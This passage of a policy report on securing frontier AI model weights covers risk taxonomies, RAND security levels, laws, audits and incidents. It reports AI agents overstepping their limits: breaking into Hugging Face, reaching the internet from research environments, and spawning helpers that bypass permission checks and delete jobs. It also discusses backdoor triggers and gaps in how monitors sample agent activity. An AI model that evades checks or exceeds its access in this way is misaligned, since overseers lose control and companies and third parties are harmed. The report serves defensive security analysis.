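| Business disruption and system failures | Failures of hardware, software, telecommunications or power | The login system goes down |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Mistakes in routine work, and trouble with trading partners or suppliers | An engineer saves a checkpoint in a public folder |

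In August 2025 the European Banking Authority kept all seven types and added 26 narrower categories beneath them, according to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025).

A defender learns little from the event type alone. A stolen checkpoint counts as external fraud whether the thief broke through several good safeguards or found the files in a public folder. Banks therefore also have to record what caused each loss. They also record when the event began, when they discovered it and when the loss entered the accounts. AI developers could usefully do the same. In Linwei Ding's case at Google, the start and the discovery would be about 19 months apart, a gap that a simple count of incidents would not show.

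### Carnegie Mellon's four classes

In *A Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks*, Cebula and Young (2010) of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute adapted the four banking causes to information security. Their taxonomy has four classes, 13 subclasses and 57 elements, and covers risks to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and the systems that hold it.

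| Class | Subclasses | Some of the elements |
|---|---|---|
| Actions of people | Inadvertent; deliberate; inaction | Mistakes, theft, lack of guidance |
| Systems and technology failures | Hardware; software; systems | Obsolescence, security settings, complexity |
| Failed internal processes | Process design or execution; process controls; supporting processes | Escalation of issues, status monitoring, staffing |
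| External events | Disasters; legal issues; business issues; service dependencies | Fire, litigation, supplier failure |

Some of the elements differ only slightly. A "mistake" is a wrong action by someone who knows the right procedure, while an "error" is one by someone who doesn't. An "omission" is a known step that someone skips, often in a hurry. The differences affect the choice of remedy, because training can prevent errors but does little about omissions.

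Three of the software elements are especially relevant to weights, and easy to mix up:

- **Configuration management** covers the improper application and management of the settings a system needs for its intended use.
- **Change control** covers changes that go through a process without proper authorisation, review and rigour.
- **Security settings** covers settings that are too relaxed or too restrictive.

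The checkpoint store in the earlier example, which every employee can read, could fall under any of three categories. The fault is in the security settings if its builders set it up that way, in change control if an engineer opened it later without review, and in configuration management if nobody can say what the settings ought to be. Settings that are too restrictive also count as faults because they can do harm, for example by stopping an on-call engineer from closing a suspicious connection.

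The process element "escalation of issues" covers missing or inadequate ways of reporting abnormal conditions to the people who can act on them.

Cebula and Young expected risks in one class to trigger risks in another, so a single incident can fall under several entries in the taxonomy. They also expected to revise it. The Software Engineering Institute's *A Taxonomy of Operational Risks for Cybersecurity* (2014), a podcast interview with Cebula, introduces the second version, which kept the four classes and updated the links from the taxonomy's elements to a US government catalogue of security controls.

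### Sorting by the attacker's route

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors by how an attacker might reach the weights. Four involve existing credentials, three involve suppliers and seven involve physical access, up to an armed break-in or a military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, or if enough of its experts vouched for the threat.

Different faults can open the same attack route. An attacker who finds an exposed key is using a single RAND vector, but the key may have been exposed because an employee pasted it into a chat, the company never paid for a vault, or nobody reviewed old keys. One fault can also open several routes, since a company that never reviews its systems may have old keys, old software and old network exceptions. RAND's list is therefore better for deciding which attacks to block, and Cebula and Young's is better for finding out what to repair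 and who should do it.

RAND's list also helps developers choose defences according to which attackers they want to stop. RAND's experts judged eight of the vectors infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers, crime syndicates and insiders, but feasible for leading states. A developer that only wants to stop criminals can leave those eight for later. A list of internal faults can't support this choice because it doesn't include attackers.

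However, RAND's vectors don't cover slow responses. In the earlier example of a theft at 2 a.m., the longest delay was the wait for a director's permission. RAND's vectors would cover only how the thief got in, while Cebula and Young's taxonomy would also cover the failure of escalation.

### Six cases in three schemes

The table shows how each scheme might classify six incidents. The entries are matters of judgement, and another analyst could defend different ones.

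| Case | Basel event type | Carnegie Mellon entries | Nearest RAND attack vectors | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads from Google | Internal fraud | Theft; status monitoring; guidance | Bribes and cooperation | Not involved |
| Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI | External fraud | Configuration management; coding practices; integration | Attacks on non-updated software; flaws in the access control system | Not reached; unclear whether reachable |
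| Anthropic's public blog files | Execution, delivery and process management | Omission; security settings; design | Incorrect configuration | None reported |
| Leak of Mistral's model by a customer's employee | External fraud | Theft; design | Additional, less secure copies | Taken and published |
| Altered TanStack packages at OpenAI | External fraud | Theft; change control; configuration management | Code incorporated into the codebase | No evidence of access; unclear whether reachable |
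| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Execution, delivery and process management | Design; information flow; escalation of issues; status monitoring | Exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access | No reported theft; unclear whether reachable |

The Carnegie Mellon entries fit best where the failure was in how a company organised its work. OpenAI's security leaders didn't know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen it. This is close to the taxonomy's definition of poor information flow. The taxonomy also describes overloaded security teams well. Its "availability" element covers cases where nobody suitable is free to act, and Cebula gave unread alerts as an example in the 2014 interview.

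Other failures fit the categories less well. Obsolescence is a hardware element, so the outdated software on OpenAI's forum has to be classified under configuration management. "Supplier failure" means that a supplier can't deliver, but TanStack's release system did deliver packages, and they were malicious.

The Carnegie Mellon taxonomy also leaves a gap between inadvertent and deliberate actions. Cebula and Young define inadvertent actions as unintentional, and deliberate ones as intended to do harm. The person who posted Mistral's model did so on purpose, but Mistral's chief executive called them "over-enthusiastic", not malicious. Hacktron's researchers broke in on purpose to report a flaw. Neither case fits either subclass. Basel's fraud types have a similar problem because they depend on bad intentions. Removing the reference to harm from the definition of "deliberate" would close this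 gap in the Carnegie Mellon taxonomy.

### Credentials have no entry

Stolen or misused credentials played a part in three of the six cases (Hacktron, TanStack and Hugging Face), but none of the taxonomy's 57 elements is about credentials. An appendix links each security control in the government's catalogue to the elements it helps with. It links the management of passwords, keys and tokens to six subclasses, which together contain 29 elements, so a badly managed key could be classified under about half the taxonomy.

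Cebula and Young could reply that a leaked key is the result of a failure, not its source. The source is a mistake, a setting that was too permissive, or a review that never happened, and their taxonomy already has an entry for each. This reply is consistent with how they built the taxonomy, and it works for any single case.

The taxonomy works less well when a company adds up its cases. Suppose ten incidents in a year involve credentials, and the analysts file three under mistakes, three under security settings, two under periodic review and two under coding practices. No category looks alarming, and nobody proposes fixing how the company issues and withdraws keys. Cebula's own account of recent breaches at retailers illustrates the problem. Attackers got in with a vendor's remote-access credentials and moved through the network to the payment terminals, and he used the case as an example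 of "complexity". That describes the network fairly, but a retailer that recorded only complexity might redesign its network and leave the vendors' logins unchanged.

Credentials therefore need their own element. It belongs under internal processes because most of the failures occur when a company issues, rotates or withdraws access. Analysts could still record the underlying mistake or setting as a second entry.

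### Agents are not people

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate frontier models. It divides the open problems into those where scientists disagree, those where frontier AI conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it. A new taxonomy entry can help with the last two kinds, but the first needs more research.

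AI agents fit awkwardly into Cebula and Young's taxonomy. Its first class covers what people do or fail to do, but agents took most of the actions in the Hugging Face break-in. The best defence of the taxonomy is that an agent is software, so its misbehaviour belongs under systems and technology failures, which cover abnormal or unexpected functioning. The taxonomy has separate entries for the mistakes of the people who gave the agents too much access or missed the warnings.

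This accounts for the faulty isolation and the missed warnings, but not for what the agents did. The software elements cover faults such as incompatible programs, wrong settings, bad code and poor testing. An agent that is denied access and looks for another way in may have none of these faults, since its code can run correctly with the settings its developer intended.

Classifying AI agents under "actions of people" would create a different problem, because the subclasses depend on what a person knew or intended. An analyst would have to decide whether an agent meant harm, and there is no agreed way to determine that.

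A new subclass for agents under systems and technology failures would be enough, since the taxonomy already covers most of the remedies, such as better isolation and narrower access. The subclass could have three elements, for misuse, overreach and mistakes. Analysts can often use the agent's instructions and permissions to tell these apart, without guessing at its motives.

### When a testing error weakens security

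Several developers decide how strongly to protect a model's weights based on how dangerous the model appears in tests. Suppose testers give a new model too little time on a set of hacking tasks and conclude that it is mediocre at them. The developer keeps the weights at SL2, though an accurate test would have led it to choose SL4. The weights are underprotected because of another department's error, even though the security team's settings all match the record and every change has gone through review.

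The taxonomy accounts for this fairly well. Its "specifications" element covers inadequately defined requirements, and the requirement here was wrong. It also includes the idea of grading protection, since its appendix links several subclasses to a control in the government catalogue for categorising systems by how much harm a breach would do.

But someone investigating the case might never look at the hacking test, because the taxonomy's "testing" element concerns tests of a software application or its configuration, and most security staff would read it that way. A model can also become more dangerous while its weight file stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the other systems around it. If a product team gives an old model new tools, last year's assessment may no longer hold.

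Adding asset classification as a process element would cover both problems. It would apply when a developer misjudged how dangerous a model was, or failed to reassess the danger after something changed. Investigators would then have a reason to ask who set the protection level and on what evidence.

### Readable weights and forgotten copies

Any server that runs a model has to hold the model's weights in readable form. An analyst could file this under "design", which covers systems that are unfit for their intended use. But that entry would always apply to every developer that runs models on ordinary hardware, so it would not help anyone distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

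Developers are better off accepting that their work requires readable weights and planning around that. RAND's method suits this because it assumes that an attacker may reach a sensitive system and looks at what would still keep them from the weights. A developer can do the same for each place where the weights are readable by listing who can log in, what the server can send out and how fast. A new taxonomy entry would add little to that list.

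Forgotten copies are different, because they result from somebody failing to do something. "Configuration management" doesn't fully cover them. The government catalogue includes an inventory of system components, but these are things like machines and programs. The inventory may correctly list a server that holds a compressed copy of a model, while the people protecting the weights don't know the copy exists.

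Cebula and Young's Carnegie Mellon taxonomy starts from a company's assets and considers what could go wrong with each one, so it can't identify a risk to a copy the company hasn't listed. OpenAI had this problem after the Hugging Face attack, when it locked down a family of research models and then found another checkpoint. RAND handles this better because it treats additional, less secure copies as an attack vector. The Carnegie Mellon taxonomy should have an element for asset inventory, with a definition that includes compressed, fine-tuned and partial copies.

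### Tampering that inspection can't reveal

The Carnegie Mellon taxonomy covers tampering more fully than RAND's list does. It includes integrity in its definition of cyber security risk, and its "sabotage" element covers deliberate damage to important assets, usually by someone with inside knowledge. RAND's list covers only theft and leaves out even the poisoning of training data. The taxonomy also covers accidental changes, such as overwriting a good checkpoint, under "mistakes", "errors" and "omissions".

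An analyst can classify tampering correctly only after someone has noticed it. An attacker might train a model to behave normally until it sees a secret phrase. If the phrase has five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly ten million years. Defenders can search more efficiently, but no known method reliably finds such hidden behaviour in a large model. A digital fingerprint won't reveal the tampering if the attacker altered the training data before anyone took the fingerprint, because the file will still match.

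Adding elements to the taxonomy can't solve this, since there may be no event to classify. The defender instead has to record which data, code and checkpoint went into each stage of training, have a separate system sign the record, and keep earlier checkpoints where the training staff can't alter them. If investigators later learn that someone tampered with the data in March, they can at least find every model trained on it and go back to a checkpoint from February.

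A developer can still make its incident records more accurate by allowing integrity to be recorded as "unknown". If intruders had write access to a checkpoint store for a week and the developer found no changes, it can accurately record "no evidence of tampering", but "no tampering" may be false.

### What past losses can't predict

Basel's rules were designed for banks, which lose money to fraud and processing mistakes all the time. For larger banks, past losses help determine how much capital they must hold. The calculation in the Basel Committee's chapter starts with a figure based on the size of the bank's business, B. It then takes the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years and multiplies them by 15 to get L. The capital requirement is

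B × ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8)

If L equals B, the logarithm is 1 and the bank holds B. If the bank has had no losses, the logarithm is about 0.54, so the bank holds roughly half of B.

Under the same rule, an AI developer with a business indicator (the measure of size) of €10 billion would have a B of €1.47 billion, which is 12 per cent of the first billion plus 15 per cent of the other nine. If it had never recorded a loss, it would have to hold about €0.8 billion. If someone then stole its weights, at a cost of €10 billion, its ten-year average loss would rise to €1 billion a year, L would become €15 billion, and the requirement would rise to about €3.1 billion. The requirement would be at its lowest just before the theft and would nearly quadruple only after the weights were gone. National supervisors can choose to ignore past losses and require every bank to hold B, which would remove the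 reward for a clean record but still wouldn't measure the risk.

Basel's loss calculation would leave out a secret theft of weights. It counts a bank's loss only if it is at least €20,000 after recoveries, and a developer whose weights a foreign state has copied may see no cost in its accounts. The calculation also leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm.

None of this counts against the seven event types, because a taxonomy can be good at identifying risks without being able to measure them. In the 2014 interview, Cebula said that his own taxonomy didn't set priorities by itself. He advised organisations to work out which services and assets mattered most, then use the taxonomy to look for risks to those.

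But a developer that wants to know how likely a theft is needs another method, because even a long record without thefts is weak evidence about the risk of rare events. Suppose five developers each go ten years without a theft, and suppose, generously, that they would have noticed one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, those 50 years of combined experience are still compatible with a risk of nearly 6 per cent a year for each developer. At that rate, a developer would have about a 45 per cent chance of having its weights stolen within a decade.

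Expert judgement, such as RAND's feasibility scores, can fill part of the gap. RAND had its experts discuss the scores in workshops and rejected claims that an attack was infeasible if a similar attack had already happened somewhere, but the scores are still rough. The systems-safety methods that Carlucci and colleagues used can identify failures that nobody has yet experienced, but can't estimate how likely they are.

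### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, without needing the weights. RAND lists distillation separately from model extraction. Researchers generally use "extraction" for attempts to reconstruct all or part of a model from its answers, while a distilled model only has to behave like the original.

Egress limits do little to prevent distillation, because the developer deliberately sends the model's answers to users. A million thousand-word answers come to about six gigabytes of text, less than 0.3 per cent of the size of a 2.1-terabyte weight file, and a rival can spread the questions over thousands of accounts.

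The Carnegie Mellon taxonomy covers the rival's side reasonably well. Its "fraud" element applies to deliberate actions that benefit someone at an organisation's expense, which would include a rival using false names to get around the developer's terms. The developer's side is harder to classify. If the developer had rules against mass collection but nobody checked for it, the failure was in status monitoring. But the developer may have done everything right, and the rival may have looked like an ordinary group of busy customers.

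In that case the developer has suffered a loss without an operational failure. Basel's definition of operational risk helps here because it excludes strategic risk. Any company that sells a product gives its competitors a chance to study it, and an AI developer accepts this risk when it opens its service to the public. How much to reveal in each answer is a business decision as well as a security one. Adding distillation to a taxonomy of operational failures would blur the distinction between strategic and operational risk, and could lead a developer to believe it had made its weights more secure when it had only got better at closing suspicious accounts. The developer should count distillation separately, and record an operational failure only if one of its own checks broke down.

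### Do schemes made for AI do better?

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, and sorted the techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from getting in to taking data out. ATLAS includes the use of stolen accounts, compromised suppliers, tampering through poisoned training data, and copying a model through the answers it gives in ordinary service. RAND drew on ATLAS but didn't adopt its structure, because RAND was concerned only with the theft of weights and wanted to spare readers outside the security industry the extra terminology.

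ATLAS suits Hacktron's break-in and the TanStack attack, where outsiders took a series of recognisable steps. It offers little on Anthropic's blog files, since reading them required no attack, or on the warnings that went astray at OpenAI. It fits the Hugging Face case awkwardly because it covers attacks on AI systems, and in this case AI systems were the attackers. An analyst could use its techniques to describe the agents' steps, but not to explain why agents in a test went on to attack a real company.

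A more ambitious scheme, *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), criticises existing AI schemes for describing risks without ranking them, and relays a similar criticism of ATLAS. It uses records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 harmful events involving AI, to define 29 groups of vulnerabilities and score each one.

Some of CORTEX's groups fit the cases well. The Mistral leak belongs under "Model Release / IP Leakage", and the TanStack attack under the supply-chain group. For the Hugging Face break-in, an analyst could combine "Reinforcement Misalignment" with "Lack of Monitoring / Audit Trails", which comes closer to explaining the agents' behaviour than anything in the other schemes. But CORTEX has no group for credentials or insiders. Ding's theft would have to go under leakage and Hacktron's break-in under insecure interfaces, and neither label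 covers how the person got access.

The scoring is a poor fit for weight theft. Muhammad and colleagues rate the likelihood of each group, L, from 0 to 5, mainly by how many incidents the database contains. They rate its impact, I, on the same scale and combine the two as

1 − e^(−k × L × I)

where k sets how steeply the score rises. Later steps adjust the result for things like regulation and existing safeguards. If L is zero, this basic score is zero no matter how bad the impact would be. They do allow a 1 or 2 for rare or emerging risks, and check their ratings against other sources. Still, toxic output and misinformation have 66 incidents in their table and model extraction has 12, so the method starts by treating extraction as much less likely. This mainly reflects what the public sees. Anyone can report an offensive chatbot, but a stolen checkpoint may leave nothing to report.

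The data also need checking before anyone relies on the scores. Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned each of the 1,200 or more incidents to a group, but the counts in their table total 624. The codes in the ATLAS column look like ATT&CK codes. The one beside model extraction, for instance, is ATT&CK's code for sending stolen data out in small pieces to avoid attention.

A developer can use all of these schemes in one incident record, because each covers a different aspect of the incident. For the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could record each internal fault under the Carnegie Mellon taxonomy, with the proposed additions for agents, credentials and inventories. It could also add the RAND or ATLAS label for each step of the attack, and two dates in Basel's style, 26 May (when agents first reached the internet) and 20 July (when the company linked them to the attack). The record also needs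 to state whether the weights were reachable. If that is unclear, someone should be assigned to find out by a set date.

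## What do standards and laws require, and can outsiders check it?

A developer's incident records are private, so outsiders have to judge its security from the standards it claims to meet, the reports it publishes and the failures that become public. The usual benchmarks are RAND's, which RAND (2024) described as guidelines, not requirements or a compliance regime. RAND also said that developers had not widely adopted any of the measures it considered most urgent, though all were feasible within a year.

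### What changes between SL3 and SL5

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The table lists some of the measures RAND adds at each level in four areas.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access | At most 20 people can copy the weights; screening every six months | Reliability checks modelled on those for US nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works with the system alone |
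| Credentials | No permanent access; permissions need renewal | Long, randomly generated passwords and keys; only verified devices can connect | No way to recover a lost key |
| Change control | Two approvals and a security review for sensitive code | At least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that reaches the weights | Mathematical proof that critical hardware works as designed |
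| Isolation | A few central stores, with interfaces that resist copying | Physically separate systems, with output limits built into the hardware | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that never release the weights |

The limit of 20 people at SL3 covers only copying. Up to 50 people may work directly with the weights in an isolated room, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through a connection that lets very little data out. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

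The 24-hour wait at SL4 is an easy way to strengthen the two-person rule. Without it, an attacker who controls two employees' laptops could propose a malicious change at midnight and approve it a minute later. The wait gives other staff a working day to notice the change.

SL5 also puts security ahead of keeping the service running. If staff lose a key, the data it protects is gone for good, because any recovery system would give an attacker another way in. If the isolated network breaks down, staff are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault.

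The isolation requirements are the hardest to reconcile with running a business. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected site each year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 2.1-terabyte model that is 105 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need 20 years to take the full file and five years to take a copy a quarter of the size. But a service that sends its customers 100 gigabytes of text a day would use up the year's allowance in about 25 hours. RAND allows several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights. If each site had its own allowance, this service would need about 350 sites. RAND says the threshold needs more research.

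At SL5, staff may take up to 50 gigabytes a month out of the isolated network. At that rate, a copy of the model weights shrunk to a quarter of their size could be taken out in ten and a half months, so the cap isn't enough by itself. Much of the protection has to come from the accompanying rule that several people review everything that leaves.

### A standard for buildings that don't exist yet

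In May 2026 a separate organisation published the first revision of an SL5 Standard, which turns RAND's highest level into more formal requirements. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay adapts a catalogue to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls, making some stricter and adding guidance on how to apply them. Security staff who know the catalogue can then see what is different about an AI data centre without learning a new scheme.

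In the general catalogue, the control on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), has two parts. An organisation must prevent information from leaving without permission and test whether it has succeeded, at intervals it chooses. A bank and a hospital could meet this in quite different ways, and the catalogue doesn't specify how much data may leave. Guidance for SL5 makes the first part much more demanding, with very low limits on outgoing data built into the hardware.

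The second part, testing, matters just as much because a limit that is wired incorrectly still looks fine in the design documents. RAND describes a suitable test at SL4. The security team places a harmless program inside the protected area, and the program repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the team learns that the isolation has failed.

The first revision of the SL5 Standard concentrates on requirements with long lead times, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing specialist skills. A developer can't easily add a shielded room or a new kind of network card to a data centre that is already full of running machines. The standard argues that developers have to start now to keep the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also accepts that private companies may be unable to meet some requirements without government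 help.

This order of work makes sense even for a developer that doubts it will ever need SL5, because the early steps mostly preserve the ability to reach it later. The developer may still build for the wrong threat, and RAND's experts disagree about whether such defences would work, which a more detailed list of requirements doesn't settle.

### Whom Anthropic's standard leaves out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to regular risk reports and has sections on redactions and outside review. Since version 3, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should have to do. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the industry recommendations name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

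Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard is less ambitious and is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. A footnote to its 2025 announcement, in a copy kept by the website AI for Less Suffering, excludes "sophisticated insider risk" and state attacks that use previously unknown methods.

The standard's coverage depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. If the term includes senior staff at the cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models, the standard leaves out many people who don't work for Anthropic and may have competing interests. It would also leave out some of the people SL3 is meant to cover, since RAND puts insiders and industrial espionage in the same class of attacker.

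Anthropic repeated these exclusions in its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's summary of the 186-page report, the company admits it does not meet the bar for stopping sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer meets it either, which may be true, but Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems to confirm it.

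The company also expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding data centres from providers whose security varies, and attackers will have better models to help them. As its own safeguards make distillation and anonymous use more difficult, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive to someone who wants the model without restrictions.

Anthropic lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, hardware keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. These correspond well to the failures in earlier sections. But the company blacked out caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six, so any one control is more likely than not to have a weakness that the public can't read about.

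OpenAI's measures are known mostly from the press. In 2025 the Ukrainian news site Babel relayed a Financial Times report, based on people at the company, that OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet and had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms. To protect the weights, it reportedly blocked every internet connection that had not been specifically approved. But in May, July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents got online from its research environments. The policy may not have covered those environments, or it may have failed there. Outsiders who read about the policy in 2025 could not have known about such gaps.

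### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duty. Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine them.

The Act doesn't define "adequate", so the details come from the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply. A developer that signs must state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's measures include a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and strong encryption. A developer may use different measures if they achieve the same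 aims. The register is especially useful because it addresses the forgotten copies that older taxonomies miss.

Signatories to the code have five days to send the authorities a first report after learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights. The same rule applies if a model copies out its own weights.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the developer stops people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission, and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't require an independent audit or set a minimum level of security. It holds developers to the level they promise, so one that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 could face a penalty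 of up to $1 million per violation, even though a developer that promises only SL2 and meets it has complied.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, the law's provision on weights covers theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency secretly copied a frontier model and used it for espionage, with no known injuries, the developer might have nothing to report in California, though it would have five days to report the same theft under the European code.

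New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred.

Short reporting deadlines help a government warn other developers, but they all run from when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that never looks for stolen copies may never have to report a theft. Requiring developers to keep logs and search for copies is therefore more valuable than shortening the deadlines again.

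### The rating of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify this, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

Some retellings state the claim more firmly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) repeats "at or below" in its main text, but its summary puts both companies below the level. None of these accounts reports who carried out the assessments, when, or whether the assessors could examine the companies' systems.

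The named experts give the claim some support. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to the Greek business site newmoney. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanked for contributing to its 2024 study, said the companies should "be required to do a lot more".

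Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed companies and governments to work together. According to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, OpenAI called protecting its models a core priority and said it used several layers of defence, some of them based on AI. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

The rating is plausible for Anthropic, because a company whose standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders would struggle to claim all of SL3. There is less to compare the rating with for OpenAI. It is also unclear what "just below SL3" means in practice, because two companies at that level could face quite different risks depending on which requirements they miss. RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A developer could meet nearly every SL3 requirement but leave an extra copy of the weights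 on a poorly guarded server, where a much weaker attacker could steal them.

### What self-reports leave out

Self-reports can be surprisingly frank about failures that no outsider would find. Anthropic's August report says contractors used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks in April. This appears to be the unauthorised use that Bloomberg reported at the time. Anthropic says it cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody reached the weights.

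But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. According to rud.is, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were off, and later revised its assessment of that risk for the worse. The failure didn't involve model weights, but an alarm on checkpoint storage could fail unnoticed in the same way.

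An outside reviewer can catch weak reasoning in a self-report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's claim that there was very little risk from models automating research. After seeing unpublished material from Anthropic, METR concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". That review didn't cover weight security either, but it shows that a developer can give outside reviewers confidential information and let them publish an unfavourable conclusion.

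### What an audit could miss

An audit of weight security compares what a company does with what it is supposed to do. It is good at finding missing procedures, such as when a developer keeps no list of its checkpoints, but much less reliable at finding a few mistakes among thousands of correct settings. Suppose a company has 2,000 permissions to its storage systems, three of which wrongly give access to the weights, and an auditor checks 50 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the three is about 7 per cent. A program that compares all 2,000 with an approved list every night would find all three, provided the list is right. This is part of the reason RAND's SL3 calls for developers to enforce their rules through software wherever they can.

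Records can also be complete without showing whether a control worked. For example, a log may name two approvers for every copy made of a checkpoint, even though the second approver never read the requests. An auditor who checks only for the names will pass the company, but the timestamps may show that the second approver spent four seconds on each request.

The most worrying gaps are in activity that leaves no records. In one incident in Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start helpers that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm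 this. The summary doesn't mention any weights being copied. If a helper had copied a file instead, nothing would have gone missing, and an auditor checking the logs would have found nothing wrong.

Partial monitoring leaves a similar gap, because a company can truthfully say "we monitor internal use" even if it checks only a small share of that use. One of Anthropic's monitors reads 0.2 per cent of a category of internal traffic in which models use tools. If an agent took 100 suspicious steps there and the monitor sampled each step independently, it would have an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) of reading at least one of them. An auditor should therefore ask what share of the activity each monitor covers, and which staff and systems are exempt.

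### Break-in tests and incident reports

A penetration test, in which a hired team tries to break in, can show that a company's defences have failed, whatever its policies say, if the team reaches the weights. An unsuccessful attempt shows only that this team didn't find a way in the time and under the rules it was given.

Those rules often decide the result. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral Systems got in only through suppliers' tools, so Anthropic would have passed a test limited to its own software. Under RAND's SL3, testers get the system's design and code, along with an employee's login, so that they can also test what an insider could do. SL4 adds a team that starts next to the weights and looks for ways to get them out. That test is more useful to a developer that assumes, as it should, that someone will eventually get past the outer defences.

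Only incident reports, among these sources, show how defences performed against unplanned events. They also show how long a failure lasted. Members of Congress noted in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the earliest of the company's testing incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have led Anthropic to find its own problem, which is a good argument for prompt public reports.

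In the same letter, the members complain that Anthropic had refused to give Congress some of the information it requested. They could express concern and ask again, but a letter doesn't compel an answer. Incident reports are also a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will report more failures than one that searches none, and may well be safer.

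### Does publishing the details help attackers?

A description of a company's defences can help someone get past them. A spy who knows which network has no alarm, or which employees can approve a copy, can save months of searching and make fewer mistakes that might expose the operation. RAND's SL4 therefore treats important details of the weight security system as secrets. Anthropic withheld the known ways to disable its internal monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. This precaution is sensible because some of the agents being monitored could read the report.

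Some security controls still work when the attacker knows about them, but others don't. A hardware limit on output of ten kilobytes per second slows a thief just as much if they know the figure. A decoy copy of the weights, placed on a server to trigger an alarm when someone opens it, is useless once the thief knows which copy is the decoy. A developer can therefore publish its output limits and keep the locations of its decoys secret.

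Secrecy can protect companies from embarrassment as well as from attackers, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work. SB 53 tries to limit this problem. It lets a developer remove material from its published framework to protect its security or trade secrets, but the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic could similarly have marked which six of its ten controls had caveats while keeping the caveats secret, although this would have given attackers a hint about where to look.

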